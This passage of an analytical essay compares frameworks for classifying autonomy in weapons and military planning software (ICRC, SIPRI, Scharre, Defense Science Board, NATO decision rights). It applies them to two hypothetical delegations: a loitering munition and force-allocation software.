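Whether a weapon is autonomous is a separate question from how much human involvement is enough. Campaigners and many governments want "meaningful human control", a phrase that the British group Article 36 introduced in 2013. ICRC (2019), which draws on civilian experience with robots, uses a longer version, "meaningful, effective and appropriate human control".

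These adjectives need practical tests. Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* describes a 2020 report by the ICRC and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute that identified three types of control. Users can restrict the weapon itself, for example by limiting its targets, area and running time. They can control its surroundings, for example by keeping civilians away. They can also supervise the weapon and intervene when necessary. Delegation A has limits of the first type, but its commander cannot intervene after launch.

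The main disagreement is over whether human decisions before launch can be enough. The Grounded Curiosity article argues that earlier human input cannot replace control while the weapon is in use, and that users must understand the weapon and the place where it will operate. At the September session, Türkiye said that the report's references to control and human judgment should not require constant direct control at every phase. Türkiye's position is reasonable for a gun firing at incoming missiles, while the article's is reasonable for a drone that searches a town for hours.

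The September report requires "control and human judgment". Like the earlier phrases, this requirement concerns a weapon's use of force, so it gives a commander no standard for how much control people should have over software that decides where to send the weapons.

### Why planning software falls outside

Planning an operation, ranking targets and assigning units are not critical functions. Software can do all three without meeting the ICRC's definition, as long as a person decides on each attack.

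There is a good case for this limit. A weapon applies force, so lawyers can review its design and expected effects before an army uses it. Planning software has no such effects of its own. A weapons treaty that covered everything contributing to an attack might cover a military weather station, Sari's example of something that helps a missile battery but is not part of it. Negotiators have already spent years on the words "identify" and "select", so they would have little chance of agreeing on rules for an entire headquarters.

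The ICRC has addressed decision-support systems separately. In 2024 it published a report with the Geneva Academy, a center for the study of the law of war, on AI in decisions about the use of force. The report defines these systems as computer tools that help people "at different levels in the chain of command" complete decision-making tasks, which includes the levels at which commanders direct forces. The same year, the ICRC published a paper by Arthur Holland Michel, a researcher on military technology, about military decision-making.

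Critics reply that software can shape an attack long before a weapon is used. Israel's Habsora system reportedly compares phone, image and location data to suggest targets, for example by checking that a suspicious phone number is at a particular address. An analyst still has to accept the suggestion, but Sari warns that automated steps may leave a person with little to do except confirm it. If the data linked the phone to the wrong apartment, a mistaken strike could follow even though no autonomous weapon was used.

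Members of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), an academic group, raised a related problem in the UN talks. A "semi-autonomous" weapon might find, group and prioritize targets, then control the attack after a person gives a "go" signal (ICRAC, 2018). Removing the person could then be as simple as changing a software setting.

Article 57 gives the critics some support. It applies to "those who plan or decide upon an attack", so the duty to check targets already covers planners. It also requires attackers who can choose between military objectives offering a similar advantage to select the one likely to endanger civilians least. If an army could cut a supply road by destroying either of two bridges, one of them beside a school, software that gave the bridge farther from the school a lower priority as a target would influence the choice this rule governs.

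The duties that protect civilians during an attack begin during planning, so the Red Cross definition's focus on attacks cannot by itself justify leaving planning software without rules. This argument does not require classifying the software as a weapon.

### Delegations A and B under the Red Cross definition

| | Delegation A | Delegation B |
|---|---|---|
| Who matches objects to a target description | The munition | People and software, before a strike |
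| Who picks among several targets | The munition, if more than one vehicle matches | Software ranks 50 targets; an officer approves or refuses each strike |
| Who decides to attack | The munition | The officer |
| ICRC definition | Autonomous weapon | Not an autonomous weapon |
| UN text of September 2026 | Autonomous weapon | Probably not an autonomous weapon |

The munition in Delegation A is an autonomous weapon under both the ICRC definition and the Pentagon's directive because its commander names only a kind of vehicle and an area. Its limits of 25 square kilometers and 30 minutes do not affect the classification, but they are the kind of restriction the ICRC wants for autonomous weapons that remain legal.

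Under the UN text, the munition would stay in the category even if its commander ordered it only to report vehicles, because it would still be capable of attacking them. The text therefore classifies the machine by its ability, whether or not anyone has given it engagement authority.

The software in Delegation B may do more selecting than the munition, in the narrow sense of picking among alternatives, because it compares 50 targets while the munition might attack the first vehicle that matches. But the software cannot attack, so the ICRC's definition excludes it. It does not fit the ICRC's description of decision support very well either, because that description covers software that helps a person decide, and Delegation B's orders to the drones take effect without anyone accepting them.

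The UN wording creates some doubt about how to classify Delegation B. If a change of settings would let the software and launchers fire without the officer, a lawyer might argue that together they are "capable of" an autonomous attack. Another could answer that the system falls outside the category because the officer determines each specific target. Both arguments would concern the software's ability to fire without approval. Its power to send 20 of 24 drones north would not affect the classification, and neither would adding another hundred drones.

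## Autonomy by human relationship, sophistication and function

The Red Cross definition depends on two functions and takes no account of how sophisticated a weapon is. Paul Scharre, who led the working group that drafted the Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons, later proposed a framework that covers both. Scharre (2015), in *Between a Roomba and a Terminator*, separates three ideas that people call "autonomy":

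- **The relationship between human and machine** is whether a person is in, on or out of the loop.
- **The complexity of the machine** runs from a simple mechanical switch to a system that learns.
- **The type of decision** is the function that the machine performs, such as braking a car or choosing a target.

Scharre and Horowitz applied these dimensions to weapons the same month in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2015). In his chapter in the Williams and Scharre volume, Scharre renamed the second dimension "the sophistication of the machine's decision making".

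### How the dimensions vary independently

Each dimension can change while the other two stay the same. Many air defense systems have one mode in which an operator must approve every launch and another in which the system fires by itself while the operator watches and can abort. Switching modes changes the human relationship but not the machine's sophistication or function.

Complexity can vary on its own too. A landmine follows one rule, exploding if the weight on it falls within a set range. Israel's radar-hunting Harpy drone is much more complex, but both can attack without anyone's approval. Scharre's comparison of a mine with a toaster shows that function can also vary separately, since both are simple and unsupervised but do very different things.

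A complex machine may need human approval to attack, while a simple one such as a mine does not. In long-range air combat, a computer identifies aircraft that the pilot cannot see, and the pilot may not even have a picture of the target. According to Scharre and Horowitz, the pilot still decides whether to launch a missile.

In practice, the dimensions affect one another. A commander is less likely to leave a munition unsupervised near a town if its software cannot tell a truck from a bus. A system's function can also limit supervision. Britain's Rapier missile system launches six seconds after detecting a target, which leaves a person little time to deliberate.

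### Why Scharre rejected a single spectrum

Like the Defense Science Board, Scharre abandoned levels of autonomy, partly because writers rarely define them the same way. A single scale from manual control to full autonomy also implies that a more sophisticated machine will take over more tasks and need less supervision, but neither is necessarily true. A thermostat that learns a household's habits is more sophisticated than a mechanical one, but it still only controls the temperature.

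For the same reason, Scharre considers "full autonomy" meaningless. No machine will perform every military task, and even one that has lost contact with its base works within limits that people have set. He prefers to ask whether a machine has enough autonomy for a particular job. In 2015 he thought undersea vehicles already had enough for some missions, because the sea has few obstacles. Ground vehicles could follow a leader in a convoy, but could not yet find their way through cluttered terrain without communications.

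Scharre also expected people to keep choosing the missions, but the three dimensions don't guarantee it. The software in Delegation B chooses each drone's mission, within goals the commander has set.

The dimensions help explain why governments disagree about which weapons are autonomous. In *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Boulanin and Verbruggen (2017) sort the definitions into three groups that roughly match Scharre's dimensions. The Pentagon defines autonomous weapons by their relationship to humans, and the Red Cross defines them by their functions. Britain's definition is based on sophistication, because it requires a system "capable of understanding a higher-level of intent and direction".

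The Phalanx gun can fire without approval but follows fixed rules, which helps explain the disagreement over whether it is autonomous. Ilachinski (2017), in *AI, Robots, and Swarms*, also emphasizes sophistication, requiring an autonomous system to respond to situations that nobody programmed or anticipated. A munition that only matches vehicles against a stored library might fail that test and still kill people without anyone's approval.

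A rule based on sophistication would also invite disputes over individual weapons, since the line between "automated" and "autonomous" is unclear.

### An open list of functions

Scharre and Horowitz list functions involved in an attack, including tracking, aiming, selecting and prioritizing targets, timing the shot and detonating the warhead. They say the list is incomplete, and they count software as a possible autonomous system, so an analyst can add "assign units" as easily as "steer". Their approach can therefore cover planning software, which definitions limited to weapons exclude.

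But the list does not rank functions by consequence or scope. "Prioritizing targets" could mean choosing which of three incoming missiles a gun should shoot first, or ranking 50 targets for an entire force. Scharre and Horowitz recognize that some functions are riskier and more significant than others, but they provide no scale for either. Like most writers on autonomous weapons, they apply the framework mainly to selecting and engaging specific targets.

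Horowitz (2016) comes closer to recording scope by dividing autonomous weapons into munitions, platforms and operational systems. But these categories describe whole systems, and one system may perform functions of very different scope. A drone that leads a group, for example, might both steer itself and direct the movements of 20 others.

As with nested OODA loops, an analyst would have to add scope to the record, but here for each function. The table below does this for the two delegations.

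| Function | Units directed | Attacks affected | Does the machine decide to attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steer the munition | 1 | 1 | No |
| Choose and attack a vehicle | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Put 50 targets in order | 39 munitions and batteries | 50 | No |
| Assign units to sectors | 63 drones, munitions and batteries | All that depend on where the units are | No |

The last column shows engagement authority, and the two before it show force authority. Steering the munition involves neither kind of authority. A full record would also include the area and duration of each permission.

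Consequence needs its own entry because it cannot be inferred from the number of units a system directs. Software that reroutes 24 supply trucks directs more units than a munition that attacks a dam, but a mistake by the munition could kill far more people.

The analyst would also need to decide how much scope counts as force authority. When an aircraft fires several Dual-Mode Brimstone missiles at once, they can coordinate to avoid hitting the same target or to strike in a set order. Four missiles that divide four tanks between them are allocating weapons across engagements, which is force authority on a very small scale. A regulator might reasonably ignore four missiles but not 400, and the three dimensions provide no threshold.

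### SIPRI's count of autonomous functions

Boulanin and Verbruggen used Scharre's functional dimension to study existing military systems because the human-machine relationship and the machine's sophistication can vary between functions of the same system. By April 2017, their dataset contained 381 systems that were in use, in development or canceled. Of these, 175 were armed and 195 were unarmed, and it was unclear whether the other 11 were armed.

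The study covered 12 major arms-producing countries, including the United States, Russia, China and Israel. The researchers used public sources such as industry guides, interviews, press releases and YouTube videos. They tried to find at least three independent sources for each system and graded the reliability of what they found.

| Area | Systems with autonomous functions | Share of dataset | Example |
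|---|---|---|---|
| Mobility | 277 | 73% | Following a route |
| Targeting | 154 | 40% | Recognizing a tank by its shape |
| Intelligence | 56 | 15% | Locating gunfire |
| Interoperability | 55 | 14% | Moving in formation |
| Health management | 42 | 11% | Detecting an engine failure |

Many systems appear in more than one row. Of the 154 with targeting functions, 49 could attack without an operator's direct involvement, and 50 left the decision to a person. For another 31, the researchers could not tell which of the two applied. The other 24, nearly all unarmed, could only pass information about targets to people or other systems.

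Most of the 49 defended ships, bases or vehicles against incoming projectiles. Only four loitering munitions in service, all Israeli, could find and attack targets by themselves after launch. Their users seemed to use this mode only against air defenses, which the munitions found by detecting radar signals. Against targets such as armored vehicles, users seemed to prefer an operator who could abort the attack until a few seconds before impact. Delegation A, which lets a munition attack a vehicle with no such operator, therefore goes further than the practice Boulanin and Verbruggen found in 2017.

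The totals do not measure how common autonomous weapons were worldwide. The dataset was not comprehensive, and it counted types of system rather than individual weapons, so a type of gun installed on hundreds of ships would count once. It left out guided missiles and torpedoes because there were too many to catalog. It also left out small loitering munitions such as the American Switchblade, which can fly for only 10 minutes.

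None of the five areas corresponds to force authority. The targeting area covers only the tactical level, and the study was limited to weapons and military robots, which excluded planning software in a headquarters. The closest area is interoperability, which includes machines that divide work among themselves. In a 2016 US Navy exercise, one person supervised 13 robotic boats that worked together to surround and harass a vessel. The project aimed to let such boats decide which of them would follow each suspicious vessel. A British and Canadian project was designing a drone that would find a target and pass the target to a smaller drone.

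In both projects, machines would allocate units or targets. SIPRI's categories put this in the same area as formation flying, which only requires aircraft to keep a set distance apart. Boulanin and Verbruggen did recognize that the debate about autonomous weapons was too narrow, and recommended that the UN talks also consider swarms and intelligence processing.

These figures are almost ten years old. In 2017 the researchers found that weapons used machine learning only in experiments, and every system in their dataset that could operate in a swarm was still being developed or demonstrated.

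Later mapping has been less systematic. Stop Killer Robots' *Increasing Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2022) reports that companies in China, Russia, Turkey and Eastern Europe had become more prominent in a field that the United States, Western Europe, South Korea and Israel once led. It also reports that nearly every country with a substantial arms industry was building autonomous functions into its weapons. PAX, a Dutch peace organization that also published the report, says its ten examples were chosen to show the diversity of these weapons. They therefore cannot be used to update SIPRI's totals or to show which functions have become more common.

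### The European Defence Agency's taxonomy

The European Defence Agency, which helps European Union countries cooperate on defense, wants a common taxonomy that treats "autonomy as a function". Under this approach, a manufacturer might describe a drone as fully autonomous when landing and supervised when searching, rather than simply as autonomous. A buyer or regulator would then know which tasks still needed a person.

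The European Defence Agency's article about the taxonomy is undated, but the work is part of a wider effort that began around 2024. Member states asked the agency for an action plan on autonomous systems, and the plan, approved on 11 January 2024, lists taxonomy as a task. The agency's *White Paper Trustworthiness For AI in Defence* (2025) also has a chapter on defining and classifying AI.

The article proposes that armed forces classify systems by type of mission, environment and the level of autonomy for each task. It gives supervised, collaborative and fully autonomous as examples of levels but does not define them, so "collaborative" could mean that a machine works with people or with other machines. It also does not list the functions to classify, which makes it closer to a proposal for a taxonomy than a finished one.

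The proposal improves on Scharre's framework by including the environment, which affects how likely a machine is to make mistakes. It also allows a function to have different levels in different phases of a mission. Neither addition shows how many units a function directs, so "assign units, supervised" could describe software that moves two drones or 2,000.

### Delegations A and B on the three dimensions

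| Dimension | Delegation A | Delegation B: directing the force | Delegation B: striking a target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human relationship | Out of the loop after launch | On the loop if staff can cancel orders in time, otherwise out | In the loop |
| Sophistication | Could be low or high | Could be low or high | Could be low or high |
| Function | Choose and attack one vehicle | Assign 63 units and put 50 targets in order | Propose a strike for an officer to approve |

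The two delegations differ most in function. They also differ in human relationship, but a commander could remove much of that difference without changing what either system does. If operators could stop the munition over a data link and staff could cancel the software's orders, people would be on the loop for both the munition's attack and the force's movement.

Technical sophistication doesn't distinguish the delegations. The munition might need advanced image recognition to tell a military truck from a civilian one, while the software could divide the coast into six equal sectors and send four drones to each. A programmer could write that rule in a few lines, yet the software would have authority over all 24 drones. A law that covered only advanced AI could therefore exclude a simple program that directs an entire force.

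The framework can partly separate what a machine is allowed to do from what it is able to do, because ordering the munition to wait for approval would change its relationship to humans but not its sophistication. However, neither dimension shows who gave the machine permission, or where and for how long that permission applies.

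## Command echelons, and autonomy at rest and in motion, in US defense planning

In 2012, the Defense Science Board told the Pentagon to abandon levels of autonomy and proposed a framework that sorts functions partly by how much of a force they concern. In 2016, the Board divided autonomous systems into "autonomy at rest", which works in software, and "autonomy in motion", which acts in the physical world. Both frameworks cover planning software, which most definitions of autonomous weapons leave out.

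### The 2012 reference framework

The Defense Science Board found that designers often gave mental tasks to a computer or a person without examining what this would mean for users, staffing or costs. Its "autonomous systems reference framework" was meant to make these choices explicit by having designers examine a system from three views. The names of two of the views change within the 2012 report:

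| What the view covers | Name in the executive summary | Name in the technical chapter |
|---|---|---|
| The level of command at which someone makes a decision | Cognitive echelon | Cognitive echelon |
| The phase of the mission | Mission dynamics | Timeline |
| Side effects across the whole system | Complex system trades space | Human-machine system trade space |

An echelon is a level of command. The Board called the framework a "candidate" and expected the Pentagon to refine it.

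### How the echelon view records scope

The echelon view describes three roles, each with a wider span of control than the one before.

| Role | Functions |
|---|---|
| Vehicle or sensor operator | Move the vehicle, operate its sensors, communicate, monitor its condition |
| Section or team leader | Plan and replan the mission, get several vehicles to work together |
| Mission commander or executive officer | Assess the overall situation, plan and decide what to do about it, manage contingencies |

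A person, a computer or both together can perform each function. In 2012, for example, a small drone often needed one soldier to fly it and another to watch its video. The Board thought a soldier could instead name a kind of object and an area to search, and existing software could work out the flight path and flag possible finds. One soldier could then supervise several drones part-time.

The Board's example of work at the highest echelon closely resembles Delegation B. A commander's staff assigns dozens of aircraft or other platforms, each with several sensor and weapon options, to dozens of targets. Staffs did this largely by hand in 2012, and the Board considered it well suited to planning software.

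The reason is the number of options. If the coast in Delegation B has six sectors and the 24 reconnaissance drones are interchangeable, there are 118,755 ways to divide the drones among the sectors, not counting the ways to match munitions to targets.

The Board saw the breadth of these decisions as a reason to automate them, but that breadth might also make a regulator cautious, because a mistake at this echelon can put the whole force in the wrong place.

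Echelon is only a rough measure of scope, since one mission commander may direct ten aircraft and another a thousand. Automation can also merge the roles. The one person who supervised 13 robotic boats in the US Navy's exercise might have been called an operator, but dividing work among the boats is a team leader's function. An analyst therefore needs to classify the function the machine performs, whatever its supervisor's title.

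The Board doesn't mention the decision to attack in its descriptions of the three roles, so an analyst could reasonably assign it to the operator who controls the weapon or to the commander who approves its use. The echelon view therefore records force authority better than engagement authority, while most definitions of autonomous weapons do the reverse.

### Mission phases and trade-offs

The timeline view divides a mission into initiation, implementation and termination, because people and machines may share the work differently in each phase. A drone might take off by itself, follow a route that a person can change, and sort its data on the return flight.

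The Board suggested that software could also help plan missions, including specifying what authority a commander may delegate and within what bounds. In Delegation A, the commander would set the limits of 25 square kilometers and 30 minutes during planning. If software proposed those limits, the commander would be relying on software both to set the bounds and to act within them.

The remaining view covers five trade-offs. Added autonomy can let a system do more, but the Board warned that improving one area can cause problems in another.

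| Trade-off | Competing aims | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness | The best result in expected conditions, or resilience in unexpected ones | The system fails when surprised |
| Plans | Efficiency, or thoroughness | The system keeps following a plan that no longer fits |
| Impact | Central control, or distributed control | Coordination takes too much effort |
| Perspectives | A local view, or a global one | Too much data slows decisions |
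| Responsibility | Short-term goals, or long-term ones | Cooperation breaks down |

The US military had expected to keep 20 drone patrols in the air but later demanded 85 around the clock. A single patrol often needed 170 people to support it. The extra data from the Predator drone required 30 percent more analysts, yet only 5 percent of what the drone collected reached soldiers on foot.

The plans trade-off describes a likely failure in Delegation B. Suppose the software assumes the enemy will land in the north, and so looks for changes mainly there. It could keep refining the northern plan while ships gathered in the south.

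The Board also listed warning signs for each trade-off. One sign under "responsibility" is that groups shift risk or blame to other units or echelons. In Delegation B, the officer approving strikes might assume that the commander had checked where the drones were, while the commander assumed that the officer would report any gap. A reviewer can use the trade-offs to look for such problems but not to determine when a design is acceptable, because the Board provided no scores or thresholds.

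### Autonomy as a delegated decision

The Defense Science Board's *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016) starts by defining autonomy as the result of delegating a decision to an "authorized entity" that may act within specific boundaries. In practice, the entity is a software algorithm. This definition is close to the idea of authority, and the munition in Delegation A fits it well because its commander delegates one decision and limits it by area and time.

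The Board also required that an autonomous system be able to put together different courses of action and choose among them, based on what it knows about the world, itself and the situation. A system that follows fixed rules without deviation is automated, not autonomous. The simple program that sends four drones to each of six sectors would therefore not count as autonomous, even if it directed all 24 without anyone's approval.

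The Board acknowledged that its 2012 report had treated the command and control of autonomous systems as an unsolved problem and had not explored it further. In 2016 it called command and control one of the most contentious uses of autonomy. It expected software to speed up target selection and mission assignment, and to help commanders redirect forces during combat.

The Board wanted only humans to have the right to change a mission's parameters or the rules of engagement, which set out when forces may attack. This would protect the commander's goals in Delegation B. It would not clearly stop software from moving drones between sectors, since a commander could see each move as carrying out the mission rather than changing its parameters.

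### Software at rest and machines in motion

The 2016 study classifies planning and expert advisory systems as autonomy at rest, and robots and self-driving vehicles as autonomy in motion. At Amazon, for example, the software that recommends products is at rest, while the robots that move goods around its warehouses are in motion.

The Board recommended ten projects that the Pentagon could begin at once and five harder "stretch problems". It grouped the ten projects by military purpose, such as protection or logistics. Its definitions of "at rest" and "in motion" would sort them as follows:

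| Class | Projects | Stretch problems |
|---|---|---|
| At rest | Warning of cyberattacks; analysis of captured computers and phones; management of radio frequencies; automated cyber response; predictive logistics | Early warning of social movements; detection of intrusions into internet-connected devices; planning of air operations |
| In motion | Clearing sea mines; laying an undersea minefield; drone support for ground units | Swarms of cheap drones |
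| Both | Data processing on board surveillance drones; a movable robotic warehouse with planning software | Vehicles that recover from cyberattacks |

More than half of the entries are for autonomy at rest. The main advantage of the Board's division is that it includes software in an office that can make military decisions, which people tend to overlook because they associate "military autonomy" with drones.

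The division is also useful to engineers. A vehicle needs sensors that work in bad weather and a way to avoid collisions. Testers need somewhere to drive, fly or sail the vehicle, but they can run planning software thousands of times on recorded or simulated data.

### Programs at rest with very different powers

Programs classed as autonomy "at rest" can differ in how much they may decide. The proposed tool for captured computers and phones would map a suspect's contacts for human analysts and would not direct anyone. The Board wanted the logistics software to forecast and also to make some decisions by itself, such as where to place critical supplies before a mission.

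If law and policy allowed it, the cyber response system would block an attack without waiting for a person. Some of its options could target the attacker's own infrastructure, so it could affect an enemy's equipment while remaining "at rest".

The air planning project comes closest to Delegation B. Planners took about 12 hours to produce a master air attack plan, which matches aircraft and weapons to targets, and had to finish it 24 hours before the operation. A large operation could occupy 40 to 50 planners. The Board wanted software to help generate a new plan within an hour of identifying the targets, and then keep comparing the plan with events so that a commander could redirect aircraft.

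It had good reason to want a faster process. During the Iraq war that began in 2003, almost 80 percent of the targets that aircraft struck had not gone through the formal planning cycle. The Board also warned that a capable enemy could start one operation to mislead American planners, then switch to another when it was too late for them to adapt.

The US Air Force's DASH tests have since shown that software can propose viable courses of action in under a minute, but the tests used individual problems rather than a whole day's air operations. The Board cautioned that better software would not be enough without changes to staffing and workflow.

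The Board described this planning software as helping the commander. The software would have force authority only if its changes to the plan took effect automatically, without the commander having to accept them. In either case, it would be an example of autonomy at rest.

### Machines in motion that allocate forces

Two of the projects for autonomy in motion would give machines almost opposite powers. In one, an undersea minefield, a very large unmanned vehicle would carry smaller armed ones to an area such as a harbor entrance. The smaller vehicles would recognize enemy ships by their sounds and radio signals and attack them on their own authority. The Board hoped they could also rearrange themselves to fill gaps in the minefield.

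In *The Pentagon Plans for Autonomous Systems*, a commentary for the Council on Foreign Relations, Zenko wrote that the Board made no specific recommendations on fully autonomous lethal systems for offensive operations. This is hard to reconcile with the Board's recommendation of a $60 million experiment with "autonomous lethal" undersea vehicles for offensive mining, although the vehicles would carry simulated explosives during the test.

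The project to support ground units would use 10 to 40 drones carrying cameras, jammers, communications equipment or weapons. Soldiers in several places would ask for help, and the drones would divide the requests among themselves without anyone directing their routes. They would need a communications link only when lethal force was involved, which suggests a person would control the strikes.

These drones would be in motion, but their authority would resemble Delegation B's. They would decide which units received help first, while people kept control over killing.

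Swarms raise a further difficulty, because they may allocate weapons without any machine assigning a task to another. In one of the Board's concepts, many small drones with radio sensors settle across an area. When one detects an enemy transmitter nearby, it flies into the transmitter and explodes. If the signal stops before the drone arrives, it settles again, on the assumption that another drone has already succeeded.

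The drones in this swarm together distribute explosives among the enemy's transmitters, though none of them commands the others. The echelon view also has trouble classifying this swarm, since nothing in it performs a team leader's function during the attack. The designers performed that function earlier, when they wrote the swarm's rules, and the commander accepted those rules by launching it.

### The Navy's study and later usage

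In 2012 a panel of the Naval Research Advisory Committee, which advised the US Navy on science and technology, agreed with the general conclusions of the Defense Science Board and other advisers who had recently studied autonomy. But the terms of reference for the committee's *Use and Acquisition of Unmanned Systems in the Department of the Navy* (2017) included a request for advice on "levels of autonomy", five years after the Board recommended dropping them.

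The resulting study adopted part of the Board's newer vocabulary, keeping "at rest" but replacing "in motion" with "mobile." The Naval Research Advisory Committee predicted that autonomy, "both mobile and 'at rest,'" would change warfare as completely as gunpowder or electricity had. For both classes, it was concerned that established methods of certifying complex systems may not work for software that learns, because training data transforms such software.

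The committee's advice on testing is less suited to software at rest. The committee wanted restrictions on early use to match the risk, and argued that the Navy should not treat a cheap system like one costing tens of millions of dollars. This makes sense for a small drone that the Navy can afford to lose, but price is a poor guide to the risk of planning software, because an inexpensive program could misdirect a fleet.

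Neither of the Board's frameworks had become a common standard by then. CNA (2017), the research organization that published Ilachinski's *AI, Robots, and Swarms*, listed the lack of a universally agreed conceptual framework for autonomy as one of the Pentagon's problems.

No available source shows the terms "at rest" and "in motion" in American planning documents from 2025 or 2026, though planners may still use them. Recent papers use other labels. Shanahan's *The Need for A Lifecycle Approach to AI-Enhanced Autonomy* (2025), a contribution to the debate over the 2025 National Defense Strategy, refers to "AI-enhanced" autonomous systems. The National Defense University's *Autonomy & Robotics at the Crossroads* (2025) treats "Autonomous Systems & Robotics" as one industry.

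In 2016 the Board recommended that the Pentagon manage these systems through their whole lifecycle, and that advice has lasted better than the Board's labels. Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, also wants this. The approach would suit planning software, because a commander can extend its reach after approval by connecting it to more units.

### Delegations A and B under both frameworks

| | Delegation A | Delegation B: directing the force | Delegation B: striking a target |
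|---|---|---|---|
| Echelon | Operator for flying and searching; unclear for the attack | Mission commander | Unclear for the officer's approval |
| Phase | Commander sets limits at initiation; munition attacks during implementation | Initiation, with changes during implementation | Implementation |
| Most relevant trade-off | Fitness: unfamiliar traffic may confuse the munition | Plans: the software may keep to an outdated plan | Responsibility: officer and commander may each rely on the other |
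| 2016 class | In motion | At rest | At rest for the software's proposal, in motion for the weapon |

The echelon view rightly separates the delegations by the level of command at which the software works. Steering one munition is an operator's function, while distributing 63 drones, munitions and missile batteries is a mission commander's. Users of this view could also see the software's role change if a commander first used it to coordinate three drones and later let it direct all the units along the coast. They would not see an expansion from 63 units to 630, because the software would still be doing a mission commander's work.

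The 2016 division also puts the delegations in different classes, but only because of where their software happens to act. If the reconnaissance drones divided the sectors among themselves, machines in motion would direct the force, and Delegation B would be in the same class as the munition, even if the same 20 drones went north with the same consequences for the south.

If the commander ordered the munition only to report vehicles, it would still be in motion and still perform an operator's functions. But the commander would no longer be delegating the decision to attack, which is a relevant difference under the Board's 2016 definition of autonomy.

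## Decision rights in command and control

The Defense Science Board's 2016 definition treats autonomy as a delegated decision. By then, command and control researchers had used a similar idea for more than a decade, but to classify organizations rather than machines. Their basic concept is the decision right, the recognized entitlement of a person, unit or system to make a given kind of decision. For example, one officer may have the right to move drones between sectors, and another the right to refuse a strike.

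### The command-and-control approach space

David Alberts and Richard Hayes, who wrote several books for a Pentagon research program, studied how computer networks might change command. They expected units that shared information to coordinate without waiting for orders. Testing this required a more exact description of an organization than "centralized" or "decentralized".

The result was the "approach space", which NATO's *C2 Agility*, a research group's report from 2013, uses to describe any organization by three dimensions:

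- Allocation of decision rights, or who may decide what. Napoleon told his corps commanders what he wanted to achieve and gave them latitude in how to do it, so he spread these rights more widely than a general who dictates every march.
- Patterns of interaction, or who communicates with whom.
- Distribution of information, or who receives which information.

An earlier NATO group placed five approaches along these dimensions. They range from "conflicted", in which organizations ignore one another, to "edge", in which the units closest to events make most decisions. The table's example, which is invented, has an army and a coast guard flying drones over the same coast.

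| Approach | What the organizations share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicted | Nothing | Both fly in the same airspace and may collide |
| De-conflicted | Limits that keep them apart | Each stays in its own sectors |
| Coordinated | Some plans, and the information those plans need | Each times its flights to cover the other's gaps |
| Collaborative | A common plan and much of their information | A joint staff assigns both forces' drones |
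| Edge | Nearly all information, with open contact between units | Crews see where help is needed and go there without orders |

For a coalition, the allocation dimension measures how many rights the members give to the group, while for a single organization it measures how widely rights are spread. A joint staff that gains control of every member's drones therefore moves a coalition toward the edge, but a headquarters that takes control of every unit's drones moves an army away from it.

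### Evidence for matching the approach to the situation

The theory's central claim is that no approach suits every situation, so commanders should choose one that fits the mission and change it when circumstances change. NATO's researchers tested this with historical cases, including the 1994 Rwandan genocide and the 2010 Haiti earthquake, and with several sets of simulations.

The simulations measured the share of test situations in which an organization succeeded. This share averaged 7 percent for organizations limited to the conflicted approach and 52 percent for those able to use all five. Almost all of this gain came from having the most networked approach available. The ability to switch between approaches added only 0.3 percentage points on average, even though the calculation assumed that organizations always chose correctly and switched instantly without any penalty.

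The simulations therefore support sharing information and spreading decisions much more strongly than they support matching the approach to the situation. One possible reason, according to NATO, is that the experiments mostly tested harder and easier versions of the same challenge, so an approach that could handle the hardest version could handle the rest.

The historical cases were more varied, but the researchers had to interpret accounts by people who were not studying command in these terms, and they revised some of their hypotheses during the work. The cases suggest that matching matters, but they cannot show how much.

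One experiment also tested whether the three dimensions need to be in balance, so that people with the right to decide also have the contacts and information to decide well. Balanced organizations reached 82 percent of the maximum effectiveness on average, and unbalanced ones 36 percent. Delegation B may be unbalanced in this way, since the approving officer has the right to refuse any strike but may have little information about where the rest of the force is. The experiment simulated only one task, so it is weak evidence about a real headquarters, but it gives designers a reason to check what information the officer has.

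NATO's combined analysis of its experiments did not support the hypothesis that more networked organizations are better at keeping to their intended approach under stress, although two of the experiments seemed to fit it. Later summaries can make the research look stronger than it was. For example, Alberts (2017), in *Agility, Automation, and Autonomy*, reports evidence for the hypothesis.

### Machines as holders of decision rights

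Alberts's paper for the Institute for Defense Analyses, an American research center, extends the theory to machines. It describes an organization as a network of decision nodes, each with certain decision rights and a relationship of authority with every other node. A node can be a commander, a robot or a program inside a communications network.

A node's autonomy depends on which decisions have been delegated to it and on whether and how anyone can override it. It does not depend on technical sophistication. A program that follows a single fixed rule and one that learns from experience have the same autonomy if both may reroute the same aircraft and an officer can cancel either program's orders.

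Alberts classifies a machine's authority to make decisions, and treats skill as a condition for granting it. An organization should establish that the machine has the necessary reasoning ability, information and communications before delegating a decision to it. Automation makes it possible for a machine to exercise autonomy, but someone still has to grant it the right to decide.

Militaries have often granted decision rights to software without thinking of it as delegation. According to Alberts, they have generally not viewed software inside networks as they view robots or subordinate officers, and have assumed that it has little autonomy.

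The US Navy's Cooperative Engagement Capability, one of the systems in the paper, lets ships combine their sensor data and fire at targets beyond their own line of sight. According to a 1995 description, it could also automatically recommend targets to each ship, based on calculations for the whole force. The software worked out how to divide attacks among ships, but the crews still made the decisions.

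Alberts also lists six degrees of autonomy and matches each with a type of override, a need for monitoring and a level of access to information. At full autonomy, nobody can override the machine, and it has extensive access to information and communications. Nobody can override the munition in Delegation A after launch either, but it doesn't fit this description because it gets information only from its own sensors.

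Alberts considers Sheridan and Verplank's levels and NASA's OODA scales inadequate for command because they consider one machine working with some number of people. Future forces will also have teams made up only of machines. A useful scale would need to distinguish kinds of decisions and record which information and contacts each requires.

No such classification of decisions existed, so Alberts proposed a starting point. A simple decision is a choice among predefined alternatives, while a complex decision requires someone or something to generate the alternatives. This distinction does not capture how much a decision covers. A program that picks one of three stored deployment plans for 63 units makes a simple decision, while a single munition that works out a new route around a hill makes a complex one.

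### Delegations A and B as decision rights

| | Delegation A | Delegation B |
|---|---|---|
| Decision rights | The munition may choose and attack one vehicle | Software may assign units and order targets; an officer may approve or refuse each strike |
| Override | None after launch | Staff can cancel orders to units if they see them in time |
| Interaction | None after launch | Units take orders from the software; the officer receives its proposals |
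| Information | The munition's own sensors | Software has reports from the whole force; the officer may see only the case for one strike |

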